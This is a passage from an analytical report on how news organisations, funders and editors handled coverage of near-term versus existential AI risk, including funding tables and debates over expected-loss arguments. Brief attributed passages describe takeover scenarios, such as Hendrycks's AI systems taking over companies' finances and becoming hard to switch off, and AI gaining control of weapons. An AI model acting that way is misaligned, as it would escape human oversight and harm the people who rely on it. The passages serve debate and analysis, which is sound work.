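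### Who pays for reporting on AI

Since 2022, charities have paid for some of the slow reporting that newsrooms cannot afford. These charities disagree about which AI risks matter most, and some state their views in their grant records.

The Pulitzer Center's work on AI mainly concerns present harms. Its fellows investigate how governments and companies use AI in areas such as policing, medicine, welfare and hiring. In its donor list, the center credits Luminate, the Omidyar Network and the Park Foundation with supporting this accountability reporting, and the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab with supporting its AI initiative. The Ford and MacArthur foundations support the AI Spotlight Series, which trains journalists. MacArthur wants the training to teach an "accountability lens" and attention to vulnerable communities affected by AI.

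The Ford Foundation has a more pointed aim. In its grant record, *Pulitzer Center on Crisis Reporting*, it says that training 1,000 journalists will help by "refocusing policymaking discourse on real-world stories rather than hypothetical scenarios". Ford thus made the case for putting present harms first part of the purpose of a journalism grant.

The Tarbell Center, also founded in 2022, gets most of its money from people worried about catastrophe. Its fellowships give early-career journalists a stipend of up to $70,000 and a nine-month placement at an outlet such as the *Guardian*, Bloomberg or *Time*. Its largest donor is Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources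 and treats preventing AI catastrophe as a priority. It listed its grant for the fellowships under "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction".

That grant was originally $575,000. A later copy of the record, Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good*, gives $999,000 and mentions a change in February 2025. Training for Good used to run the fellowships. Civic Tech Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists other donors, including the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

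Tarbell funds stories about nearer-term AI issues as well as the far future. In June 2026 it offered grants of $1,000 to $20,000 for reporting on six subjects, including the effects of AI on labour and its use by governments and armed forces (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting*).

AI companies also fund newsrooms, in larger amounts. Two Axios articles, *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024) and *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026), describe two such programmes. The money supports local news organisations and their use of AI, not coverage of AI.

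| Funder | Recipient | Amount and date |
|---|---|---|
| Ford Foundation | Pulitzer Center, AI Spotlight Series | $275,000 in April 2024, $250,000 more in May 2025 |
| Humanity AI, a pooled fund of ten foundations including Ford | Pulitzer Center | $500,000 in 2026 |
| Open Philanthropy | Tarbell fellowships | $575,000, later $999,000 |
| Future of Life Institute | Tarbell | Between $100,000 and $1 million, 2024 |
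| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tarbell | Between $100,000 and $1 million, 2024 and 2025 |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | Lenfest Institute, for local newsrooms | $5 million and $5 million in credits, October 2024 |
| OpenAI | American Journalism Project | $5 million and $3 million in credits over two years, July 2026 |

Readers cannot tell from the table which side spends more, because the Pulitzer Center names several donors without saying how much they gave, and Tarbell reports some gifts only as a range.

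The news site Vox launched Future Perfect, a section that draws on effective altruism, in 2018 with support from the Rockefeller Foundation, which is not part of that movement. In 2022 the family foundation of Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire and a major donor to effective altruist causes, gave the section a grant for a reporting project. Vox paused the project after Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed that November.

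### The money behind the warnings

Weiss-Blatt thinks journalists have neglected the much larger flow of donations to people and organisations warning of extinction. Techdirt published an early version of this criticism at the end of 2023, estimating that effective altruist organisations had spent half a billion dollars since 2014 on work about existential risk from AI, excluding nearer concerns such as fairness, privacy and jobs. Open Philanthropy had provided over 90 percent of the Center for AI Safety's funds, and Musk nearly 90 percent of the Future of Life Institute's.

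In Freethink, Weiss-Blatt complained that stories about extinction rarely mentioned the main donors, Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Reporters who cover a warning about extinction should ask who is giving it, what ideas shaped it and who pays for that person's work. Weiss-Blatt asks them to tell readers where the warnings come from, not to denounce every effective altruist.

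The figure for Musk's share of the Future of Life Institute's money seems to conflict with Weiss-Blatt's later statement that the institute received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021. Both can be true only if they refer to different periods, so a reporter who repeated either one without a date would mislead readers about who paid for the pause letter.

The claim of neglect is also hard to assess, because Weiss-Blatt does not count how many stories about extinction named a funder. Some reporters did investigate the funders. *Politico* reported in 2023 that a group with close ties to Open Philanthropy had paid for AI fellows in Senate offices, and its critical stories bothered the foundation, according to *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025). Weiss-Blatt's complaint could still be right if daily stories left the funders out. Checking a few hundred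 reports on the 2023 statements would show whether they did.

The same questions apply to people who put present harms first. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists 2026 grants of $500,000 each to the Pulitzer Center, the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded. A journalist on a Pulitzer Center fellowship who quotes Gebru may therefore be quoting somebody whose institute shares a funder with the fellowship. Readers might want to know about that link, as they might about Moskovitz's money, but the funding does not make Gebru wrong about biased algorithms or extinction less likely.

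### OpenAI's complaint and the replies

A shared funder caused a dispute in late 2025. In October, NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits critical of it as part of its legal battle with Musk. The nonprofits considered the demands too broad and a form of intimidation. One group in the story was the Future of Life Institute.

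According to Tani, OpenAI complained privately to NBC that Tarbell was paying the reporter and that the institute was one of Tarbell's donors. The company was frustrated by the funding, not the reporting. NBC quietly added a disclosure. OpenAI declined to comment to Tani.

Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, replied that there was a "strict firewall" between the centre's funding and what fellows write, and that Tarbell never directs coverage, assignments or angles. Crosson found it telling that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting and had not addressed its findings. Coefficient Giving said it had no involvement in coverage decisions. People familiar with the arrangements at NBC, Bloomberg and Vox Media told Tani that the fellows answer to the newsrooms' own editors. Transformer, the newsletter Hashim edits, is published by Tarbell and funded mainly by Coefficient Giving. Its *Editorial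 standards and ethics* also promises independence.

Tani thought the fellows had produced legitimate scoops, some of them critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI, but he still warned editors to think twice about accepting reporters paid by an outside group with a point of view. His employer, Semafor, had briefly taken on a Tarbell fellow but ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work.

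A harsher article, the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, reviewed stories by the 2025 fellows, who numbered 16, up from 7 the year before. It found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. Most of its examples, however, concern present harms, including deepfakes, bigoted output, cheating, the energy use of data centres and chatbots that could encourage self-harm. Any donors who wanted stories about extinction got few among these examples, even though a critic of the fellowship chose them. Donors may still benefit, since stories about any kind of harm can build support for regulating AI companies.

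The promises of independence cover whether a donor dictated a story, but not the influence donors may have over who becomes an AI reporter and what that person learns first. A reporter free to write every word could still have the job because a funder preferred one subject to another. In its appeal to donors, Tarbell lists journalists' scepticism about transformative AI among the problems it wants to solve, and hopes every major newsroom will have reporters with a deep understanding of "societal-scale risks". The Pulitzer Center also chooses fellows and trains reporters, with money from a foundation that wants less talk of hypothetical scenarios.

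Funding records show who paid whom, how much and for what stated purpose, but not whether a story would have been different without the money. In May 2025, ProPublica, which published "Machine Bias", joined the programme funded by OpenAI and Microsoft (Lenfest Institute, 2025). That alone is no reason to think it has covered either company less critically. Better evidence of funders' influence would come from comparing the risks that Tarbell and Pulitzer fellows went on to cover with those covered by applicants who narrowly missed a place.

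## What editors said when they put present harms first

Some editors deliberately tilted their AI coverage towards one kind of risk and wrote down their reasons, though newsroom routines and funding can also tilt coverage without anyone deciding to. The best evidence of an institution's position is an unsigned editorial, a rule for its reporters, or an explanation from the editor in charge, rather than an outside contributor's essay or a news report.

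### *Nature* in 2016 and 2023

The journal *Nature* has taken a position on AI risk at least twice. Early in 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, gave its mocking annual "Luddite award" to a group of people worried about AI, including Musk and Hawking. *Nature*'s editors replied that April in *Anticipating artificial intelligence* (2016). According to Xavier Symons in *Artificial concerns?*, they defended the two men's "legitimate concerns" and accused the think tank of "fanciful futurism".

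The editors wrote that machines able to outperform people at everything might improve themselves beyond human control and might have interests that conflict with ours. They said this scenario "cannot be discounted", but it already had most of the public's attention, and they thought it misleading to treat every concern about AI as a fear of runaway machines. They then described "more immediate risks": wider surveillance, cyberattacks on cities and industries that rely too heavily on AI, weapons that make lethal decisions on their own, and permanent mass unemployment.

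In late June 2023, about a month after the extinction statement, the editors returned to the subject in "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They reported that many researchers and ethicists were frustrated by doomsday talk. They argued that the image of an all-powerful machine spurs countries to compete to build and control it, which helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. They also objected that such talk lets "a homogeneous group of company executives and technologists" dominate the discussion. They quoted Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI, as saying that letters from industry leaders were drawing boundaries around "who counts as an expert".

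The editors also wanted the coming British summit to include researchers who study AI's harms and people from communities at risk of them. They ended by calling stories about existential risk "fearmongering" and "not constructive". Huw Price and Matthew Connelly quoted those words in their reply, *Nature and the Machines* (2023), and urged the journal to reconsider.

In their 2016 editorial, the editors sided with famous people who warned about AI, against a think tank that mocked them. In 2023 they criticised the warnings, which the heads of leading AI companies had by then signed. The company heads' involvement may explain much of the change in tone, since a warning from Hawking would have been hard to see as marketing.

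The editors' views of the extreme scenario are easier to reconcile than the wording suggests. In 2016 they made a claim about what might happen, and in 2023 they objected to the effects of talking about it. Someone can believe that a catastrophe is possible and still think that discussing it in public does more harm than good. The final sentence of the 2023 editorial contrasts existential risks with "actual risks", which implies that extinction is not an actual risk, but neither objection gives a reason to believe that.

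The near-term dangers changed as well. Most of those on the 2016 list were still forecasts. The editors wrote that AI "could" make surveillance more powerful, and they called mass unemployment a "spectre" that was "perhaps all too real". ProPublica didn't publish "Machine Bias" until the following month. By 2023 the editors could point to risks that existed "today". They also warned that an arms race in military AI was raising the risk of "catastrophic conflict", so they were willing to discuss a catastrophe caused by weapons that governments were already developing, though not one caused by a machine that nobody had yet built.

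The economist Tyler Cowen disagrees with people who fear extinction from AI, but in Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023) he complained that Nature's editors had dismissed their concern "pretty summarily, without engagement". He also told those who fear extinction that they had "utterly and completely lost the mainstream debate", including among scientists. One editorial is weak evidence for that claim, and Grace and colleagues' survey that year showed that many AI researchers shared the worry.

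### Outside opinion, with headlines attached

Etzioni's 2016 article in *MIT Technology Review* attacking Bostrom's fears belongs to a different category, because Etzioni was an outside researcher. Its headline was "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". For evidence, Etzioni surveyed fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence about when superintelligence would arrive. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 people replied, a response rate of 41 percent. None expected superintelligence within 10 years, 7.5 percent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent expected it in more than 25 years, and 25 percent said never. Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw a threat.

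Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, objected that Etzioni had never asked the experts he surveyed whether AI was a threat. Russell had taken part and answered that superintelligent AI was "more than 25 years" away, but he was worried all the same. Bostrom had asked highly cited researchers about the outcome as well as the date, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would be bad or catastrophic for humanity. Dafoe and Russell said Etzioni's figures would equally support the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". They wrote that ignoring a danger because it was more than 25 years away would also mean ignoring catastrophic climate change.

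Etzioni replied that scientists should base statements about AI risk on data, and that the survey had provided some. Etzioni also apologised for quoting an anonymous researcher who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work.

*MIT Technology Review* avoided taking a side by printing both. Its editors may still have influenced readers through the headline, since editors usually write headlines. AI Impacts lists Etzioni's article under a milder headline, "Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think". The survey's questions were only about dates, so its results could not support either headline.

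In its February 2024 issue, *Scientific American* printed an essay by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, the research director of Gebru's institute, under the title "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction". The online version, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, ends with a notice that the opinions are not necessarily the magazine's, but a reader who saw only the print title might assume they were.

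Hanna and Bender began with wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography. They then discussed software that helps employers underpay workers, and the poorly paid people who label disturbing material so that chatbots will not produce it. They wanted policymakers to rely on peer-reviewed research, and accused corporate laboratories of publishing "junk science" that outsiders could not reproduce.

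Their list of harms would be valid whatever AI later became able to do. Their dismissal of extinction is easier to undermine because it depended partly on their view of chatbots, which they compared to "enormous Magic 8 Balls" and said could not reason. That description fits the systems of 2026 much less well than it fit early ChatGPT.

### Rankings inside news reports

In June 2023 *MIT Technology Review* published a long article by its journalist Will Douglas Heaven about why so many people had begun talking about existential risk. The blogger Jonathan Low (2023) reposted it as *The Reason Extinction Risk Has Become AI's Biggest Meme*. Heaven interviewed people on both sides. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said the organisation chose the phrase "risk of extinction" because "existential risk" could mean many things, and it did not want readers to think of a damaged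 economy. In 2015 Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, had compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. By 2023 he was "keeping an open mind", though he still struggled to see how AI could cause extinction.

But Heaven also ranked the risks without attributing the judgement to anyone. Heaven wrote that existential scenarios rest on "a string of what-ifs, which makes them sound like science fiction". Emphasising them over harms such as discriminatory hiring "refocuses regulators' attention on hypothetical problems", Heaven wrote, and people with limited budgets and attention spans might overlook the lesser harms. Heaven presented this claim, the distraction hypothesis, as fact in a piece of reporting, and quoted several people who found it plausible but did not name a regulator whose attention had shifted.

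Two of the magazine's newsletters took up the subject in the same month. For *It's time to talk about the real AI risks*, Ryan-Mosley (2023) followed sessions of RightsCon, a digital rights conference, and noticed how little they resembled the warnings from Silicon Valley. The newsletter listed misinformation, biased training data and outputs, and the erosion of privacy as "clear, well-documented harms," and its title presented these as the "real" risks.

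Gideon Lichfield, then the top editor of *Wired* and previously of *MIT Technology Review*, complained at the same conference that everyone was "jumping into the void holding our noses" because Google and Microsoft were trying to beat each other. His complaint was about haste, which could worry someone who put either near-term or long-term risk first.

In *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*, Heikkilä (2023) reported from an event at Meta's Paris headquarters, where the company's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, called the idea of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous". Heikkilä noted that Meta had been slower than its competitors to release advanced products and was counting on an open-source approach to catch up. Critics often ask what people who warn of extinction stand to gain, and Heikkilä asked the same question about a company that dismissed those warnings.

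All three journalists worked for the magazine, and their articles leaned towards present harms. This is some evidence of staff opinion in June 2023, but a newsletter is more like a signed column than an editorial, which would state the magazine's own position.

The *Washington Post* published Nitasha Tiku's report "How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse" about a week after *Nature*'s second editorial. Price and Connelly complained that the report called extinction from AI "a purely hypothetical risk". A summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, describes the report more fully. Tiku interviewed Gabriel Mukobi, who had organised an AI safety group at Stanford, and Paul Edwards, who taught a course there on human extinction. She also quoted Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, who said that present harms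 deserved a robust response.

An Open Philanthropy employee thanked Tiku on the forum for letting the foundation respond to several points before publication. The employee confirmed the article's report that the foundation had spent nearly half a billion dollars in the area over eight years, but added that less than 5 percent had gone to student activities. A reader who saw the large figure in a story about students could easily have imagined groups much better funded than the typical one, which had a budget for food, books and an annual retreat.

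People on the forum, many of whom presumably sympathised with the students, disagreed about whether the report was hostile. One thought it "pretty supportive". Another objected that the autonomous weapons that worried Edwards were just as hypothetical as rogue AI, yet Tiku had used that word only for the students' fear. The objection is fair. A reporter can use an adjective to rank one danger below another without having to defend the choice as an editorial writer would.

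### *TIME* and the *Bulletin*

*TIME* made the opposite choice for its June 2023 cover, which read "The End of Humanity", with the letters A and I glowing, above the question "How Real is the Risk?" TheWrap's *Time Cover on AI Declaring 'End of Humanity' Slammed as Fake News* collected angry reactions from Twitter, where one user called the cover inaccurate and dangerous and another recalled *TIME*'s old cover about the Y2K computer bug. *TIME* did not answer TheWrap's request for comment before publication. A few tweets are not evidence of what most readers thought. The cover's question also does not amount to a claim that extinction matters more than anything else, but the cover is a magazine's most prominent space, and only its editors can decide what goes there.

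*The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (Hendrycks, 2023), an outside contribution to the cover package, described a chief executive who lets an AI assistant draft emails, then run the inbox, then use the company's bank accounts. More cautious rivals fall behind, until AI-run companies control the economy and people can no longer take it back. Hendrycks argued that competition acts on AI systems as natural selection acts on animals, favouring those that gain influence and are hard to switch off.

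Hendrycks's present-day example was social media, where companies keep the algorithms that hook users and drop those that don't. In his argument, this familiar harm is an early stage of the catastrophe, so the two do not compete for attention. *TIME* published the essay, labelled as opinion, the day after his organisation released the extinction statement. The byline identified him as the organisation's director.

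*TIME*'s editors were interested in more than extinction. An email promoting an earlier cover story, *The AI Arms Race Is Changing Everything* (2023), told subscribers that they should be at least as concerned as excited about the technology. In August *TIME* ran another outside essay, Brauner and Chan's *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), whose full headline adds that these risks are no reason to avoid talking about present harms too.

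John Mecklin, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which veterans of the atomic bomb project founded in 1945, said in 2022 that the *Bulletin* covers "the most important things first and most strongly". He argued that unless people attended to existential issues before other issues, "there won't be a civilization for those issues to play themselves out in". *Nature* gave the opposite advice in 2023.

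Mecklin was thinking mainly of nuclear weapons and climate change. In 2020 he estimated that each took up about 40 percent of the *Bulletin*'s attention, while new technologies such as AI mattered chiefly because they could make those two threats worse. When the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) asked him about the extinction statement in June 2023, he said such warnings would be useful if they led governments to start managing the technology. But he noted that experts disagreed about whether superintelligent machines would ever exist and how long they might take to arrive.

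CJR's interviewer thought Goudarzi's coverage of the statement for the *Bulletin* had sounded sceptical. Goudarzi had asked why companies kept releasing a technology they feared, and suggested that if they were so worried, "maybe it's time to put the brakes on". Mecklin replied that the article simply reported the statement and the different views of it. He said the *Bulletin*'s staff and contributors had always disagreed with one another, and that its chief executive had recently co-written a *Newsweek* article headlined "AI Is the Nuclear Bomb of the 21st Century".

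An editor who puts existential risks first still has to judge whether AI is one before deciding how to cover it. Mecklin's answers left that question open.

### Newsroom guidelines

The Associated Press (AP), the American news agency, came closest to setting a general rule. In August 2023 it added a chapter on covering AI to its Stylebook, which many other newsrooms follow. Nicole Meir's *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook* lists "focusing entirely on far-off futures over current-day concerns" among the pitfalls the chapter warns against. Poynter (2023) reported that Amanda Barrett, who oversaw AP's standards, considered the advice on coverage as important as AP's rules for using AI in its own work.

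The word "entirely" makes this a mild preference, since a reporter who wrote about both extinction and biased algorithms would be following the advice. But Meir's summary includes no matching warning against covering only current concerns.

AP also lists questions that reporters should ask about an AI tool, such as where people use it, how well it performs, who makes money from it and which communities it might harm. Reporters can answer these questions about a hiring program, but they cannot answer most of them about a machine that does not exist, so working through the list tends to produce a story about present harms. AP also tells reporters not to quote company representatives on the power of their technology without checking what they say. This rule applies to both kinds of risk, because a chief executive who warns that AI could end humanity is also making a claim about how powerful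 the company's technology is, or soon will be.

Garance Burke, the investigative reporter who led the work on the chapter, said in *Choosing Our Words Carefully* (Hendrix and Rand, 2023) that she wanted to get journalists out of a "hype and doom cycle" and away from quick stories based on press releases. When Hendrix mentioned the chapter's remark that people have for decades told stories about AI wiping out humanity, Burke advised reporters to "step outside of those narratives" and treat AI like any other beat. In Reuters Institute's *Focus on the humans, not the robots* (2023), she said that coverage can have lasting effects on law and public policy. She did not say that extinction was impossible or unlikely.

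More recent guidelines mostly concern how journalists use AI. Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025), for example, helps news organisations tell readers how they use AI. Roush (2026), in *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*, reports that AP enlarged its AI chapter in May 2026 and lists new entries for "AI agent", "AI slop" and "vibe coding". These entries explain terms and do not rank risks. No known newsroom guideline from 2025 or 2026 explicitly puts either near-term or long-term AI risk first, though news organisations don't publish all their internal rules.

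Without common standards, reporters have made their own. The Objective's *Should journalism have an industry-wide ethics policy for covering artificial intelligence?* (2026) found that journalism organisations had issued no consistent guidelines on covering generative AI, and that technology reporters disagreed about whom to believe. Jasmine Sun, who writes for the *Atlantic*, thinks reporters should accept that AI executives mean what they say, even when the executives are wrong. Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks the companies are "actively incentivized to mislead you". Casey Newton, who runs the newsletter Platformer, declined an interview because he was still thinking about the question.

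If a chief executive warned of extinction, a reporter following Sun's approach would examine the executive's belief, while one following Zitron's would look for the sales pitch. Neither Sun nor Zitron offered a rule about which risk to cover first.

### The reasons they gave

Few of the people who put present harms first were editors speaking for a publication. Most were contributors or people whom reporters quoted, and they gave five main reasons.

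- Evidence: present harms are on record and extinction is not. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, told Heaven that there was no more evidence of existential risk from AI in 2023 than in 1950. Karina Vold, a philosopher who signed the extinction statement, had acknowledged part of the problem in a 2017 paper. Because such a catastrophe would be unprecedented, she wrote, arguments that AI might cause one have to be theoretical.
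- Urgency: some people are suffering now, while superintelligence may be decades away. *Nature*'s editors wrote of "more immediate risks" in 2016, and Etzioni's survey was an attempt to put a date on the alternative.
- Distraction: extinction uses up attention that other harms need. Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice president of AI research, gave Heikkilä a mathematical version. People usually compare risks by multiplying the probability of each outcome by its cost. If someone treats the cost of extinction as infinite, then any probability above zero makes the result infinite too, and no ordinary harm can ever outrank it.
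- Company interest: warnings of extinction help the companies that give them. François Chollet, then at Google, told Heaven that fear makes a company's work look powerful. Critics disagreed about what the companies wanted from governments. *Nature*'s editors thought doomsday talk weakened the case for regulation, whereas LeCun suspected OpenAI of wanting rules that would "slam the door" on competitors.
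- Whose voices are heard: executives and technologists define the danger, and the people whom AI already harms have little say. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch asked "Whose extinction?" when Ryan-Mosley raised the future of humanity, and called the concern "a bit cynical" while marginalised people were already being harmed.

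## Do the reasons for putting present harms first hold?

The reason about evidence is the closest of the five to a reporter's daily work. A reporter can check a present harm against records and victims' accounts, but can confirm only that somebody has forecast extinction, not that the forecast is right.

### What a reporter can check

Academic research does little to fill this gap. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and concluded that nobody can prove or disprove the futures these papers describe, only judge how plausible they are. Some researchers gave numbers anyway. One paper argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Another suggested that a particular kind of AI system could reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 0.05 percent, a figure that readers might mistake for a measurement if they saw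 it alone.

More surveys of experts would not solve the problem, as Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) explain in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions. We can estimate the chance that a coin lands heads by watching many flips, but estimates of the chance of human-level AI by 2030 come from asking people about something that has never happened. Asking more experts gives a better estimate of what experts think, but not necessarily of the risk.

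This is a good reason to treat forecasts differently from findings and to tell readers who made them, but a weaker reason to leave them out. Newspapers print predictions about elections and interest rates every day, although those forecasters at least have a record that readers can check.

Some forecasts also come with evidence that a reporter can examine. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986, killing all seven crew members. About six months earlier, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, had warned their managers in a memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order". The day before the launch, with freezing weather on the way, the engineer Roger Boisjoly and four colleagues argued for hours against going ahead. Thiokol's managers agreed at first, then overruled them under pressure from NASA.

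A reporter who had obtained that memo could have published a documented story about the disaster before it happened. Singer and Endreny found no mention of risk in the shuttle stories they monitored before the accident. The equivalent for AI would be a company's internal test results or an employee's written warning.

### "Big bang, low bar"

*Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), a reply to *Nature*'s 2023 editorial, also uses the Challenger case as its main example. Price defends the risk-management principle that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Hospitals already apply this principle. In an example that Price and Connelly borrow from the philosopher Heather Douglas, emergency doctors test many healthy people with mild chest pain because sending home one person with a heart attack is much worse than an unnecessary test. Criminal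 courts accept the opposite error, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

Price then asks how small a risk from AI would be acceptable. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a shuttle, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted estimated the chance at about 1 in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly 100,000 flights a day and about three serious accidents a year, or about one accident per 10 million flights. Price offers that rate as a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out humanity.

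The comparison is loose, because the aviation figure comes from millions of flights and humanity would take this risk only once. But the exact limit hardly matters, because more than a third of AI researchers in Grace's 2023 survey gave at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as extinction, which is a million times Price's limit.

However, if tiny probabilities matter whenever the claimed disaster is big enough, anyone could stop anything by imagining a bigger disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. A NASA official seems to have had a similar worry when he asked Thiokol whether it wanted him to wait until April to launch. Price accepts that the problem is real and would rely on experts to tell serious warnings from invented ones. But he thinks it does not apply to AI, because the probabilities researchers give are much too high to count as tiny.

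In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues reject those probabilities and consider extinction by a rogue superintelligence extremely unlikely. They compare worrying about it to Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of hell is reason enough to believe in God. They also point out that humanity spends relatively little on preventing asteroid strikes, because a strike is improbable and other problems are more pressing. If they are right about the odds, the comparison is fair. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how likely extinction is, which Price's principle cannot settle.

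The principle still gives editors a reason not to dismiss extinction without very strong evidence, as *Nature*'s editors did when they called such stories fearmongering. But editors who accept it can still put present harms first, just as an airline that takes a one-in-10-million crash seriously still has to deal with tonight's cancelled flights.

### One percent of eight billion

People who would put extinction risk first often appeal to expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* gives a small-scale example. If a chatbot has a 1 percent chance of giving wrong medical advice, and the average liability claim costs $500,000, the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation.

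One argument for putting extinction on the front page every day depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If there were a 1 percent chance that AI kills all eight billion people alive today, the expected loss would be 80 million deaths, far more than any known present harm from AI.

| Assumed chance of extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million |
| 1% | 80 million |
| 0.05% | 4 million |
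| 1 in 10 million | 800 |

Some calculations also count everyone who might be born in the future, which makes even the last row enormous. Loi and colleagues object that concerns about people alive now can then never compete. They also object to the multiplication itself, because they don't see respect for human rights as a quantity that a large enough number can outweigh.

An editor has to decide what one more article would change, so 80 million expected deaths would be the wrong number to use even if everyone agreed that the risk was 1 percent. If an article about extinction led to a safety measure that lowered the risk by one in a billion, it would prevent eight expected deaths, whether the risk started at 1 percent or 10 percent. The 500th article in a month to repeat the same warning might prevent none. It could even do damage if it encouraged governments to race for powerful AI, as *Nature*'s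 editors feared.

Suppose also that the same reporter could investigate a program that is about to accuse 5,000 innocent families of benefit fraud, and that the investigation would have a 10 percent chance of getting the government to withdraw it. On average, the investigation would spare 500 families. It is hard to compare eight lives with 500 families, and the one-in-a-billion figure could easily be a thousand times too high or too low. The 10 percent is a guess too, but an editor can improve it by looking at what earlier investigations achieved. Reporters who cover harms they can check can also find out whether their stories helped, which is a less familiar advantage of such coverage.

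### Warning signs and finite attention

The argument that present harms should come first because they are more urgent has weakened as the forecast dates for advanced AI have moved closer. Brauner and Chan wrote in 2023 that Hinton expected AI to broadly surpass people's cognitive abilities within five to 20 years, and that even 20 years was little time to create global rules. If Christiano's more recent warning is right, there may be only three years to create them.

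Richards and colleagues make a better version of the argument, which does not depend on dates. They think humanity would see the danger coming. AI systems need people to supply electricity, build chips and maintain equipment, so an AI that killed everyone would destroy its own support unless machines already ran the mines, factories and power plants. An AI could also kill on a large scale if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, but governments would first have to build systems that gave it that control. Richards and colleagues call these steps "checkpoints" at which people could intervene. In the meantime, they would concentrate on dangers such as mass surveillance and manipulation.

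But someone has to watch the checkpoints, and if reporters ignore long-term risk until the danger is obvious, the public may not hear that an army has automated a weapon it shouldn't have. There may also be little warning. According to Bareis and colleagues, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, suggests that clear evidence of AGI might appear only within two years of its arrival. The checkpoint argument is a good reason to investigate military automation instead of reporting another prediction of doom, but both stories are about long-term risk.

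Richards and colleagues also make a careful case for the distraction hypothesis. Governments pass only so many laws a year, and researchers can study only so many problems. They claim that putting extinction first may hinder work on known harms, but that "the converse is not true". Their best example is a rule against releasing AI models openly. It might stop a dangerous system from spreading, but it could also make AI less transparent and help a few companies dominate the market.

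This asymmetry is less clear than they suggest. If attention is finite, stories about deepfakes use up some of it too. Richards and colleagues also concede that some research on existential risk, such as work on detecting manipulative behaviour in AI systems, would bring benefits now. Price and Connelly think it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once. Researchers have used experiments and polls to test how much attention one risk takes from another.

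### Who gains from a warning

Kayser-Bril (2026), AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism, uses history to make the company-interest argument. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* begins in December 1953, when American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss scientific findings that might lead the government to curb smoking. They decided to ask for more evidence instead of attacking the findings directly, and other industries copied them.

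Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies are doing something new by talking about enormous future dangers, since even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe. In his view, this talk makes current harms seem small and suggests that only the makers of AI can control it. He notes that the executives who called for a pause in March 2023, including Musk, did not pause. At the time, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act, which threatened the companies' profits. Kayser-Bril also accuses Musk of using the same trick in 2013, when he promoted the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory, to block plans for a high-speed railway in California.

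Kayser-Bril writes that official documents from a few years ago never listed societal collapse among the risks of AI, citing an American example from 2016 and a European one from 2021. But *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) mentions a 2021 report by the US National Intelligence Council that named "runaway AI" as an existential risk, alongside engineered pandemics and nuclear war. So some officials were taking the idea seriously before the open letters of 2023.

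The tobacco comparison also suits its purpose poorly, because a claim can serve a company and still be true. If a cigarette executive had announced in 1953 that smoking caused cancer, reporters would have been right to question the motive, but the announcement would have been true.

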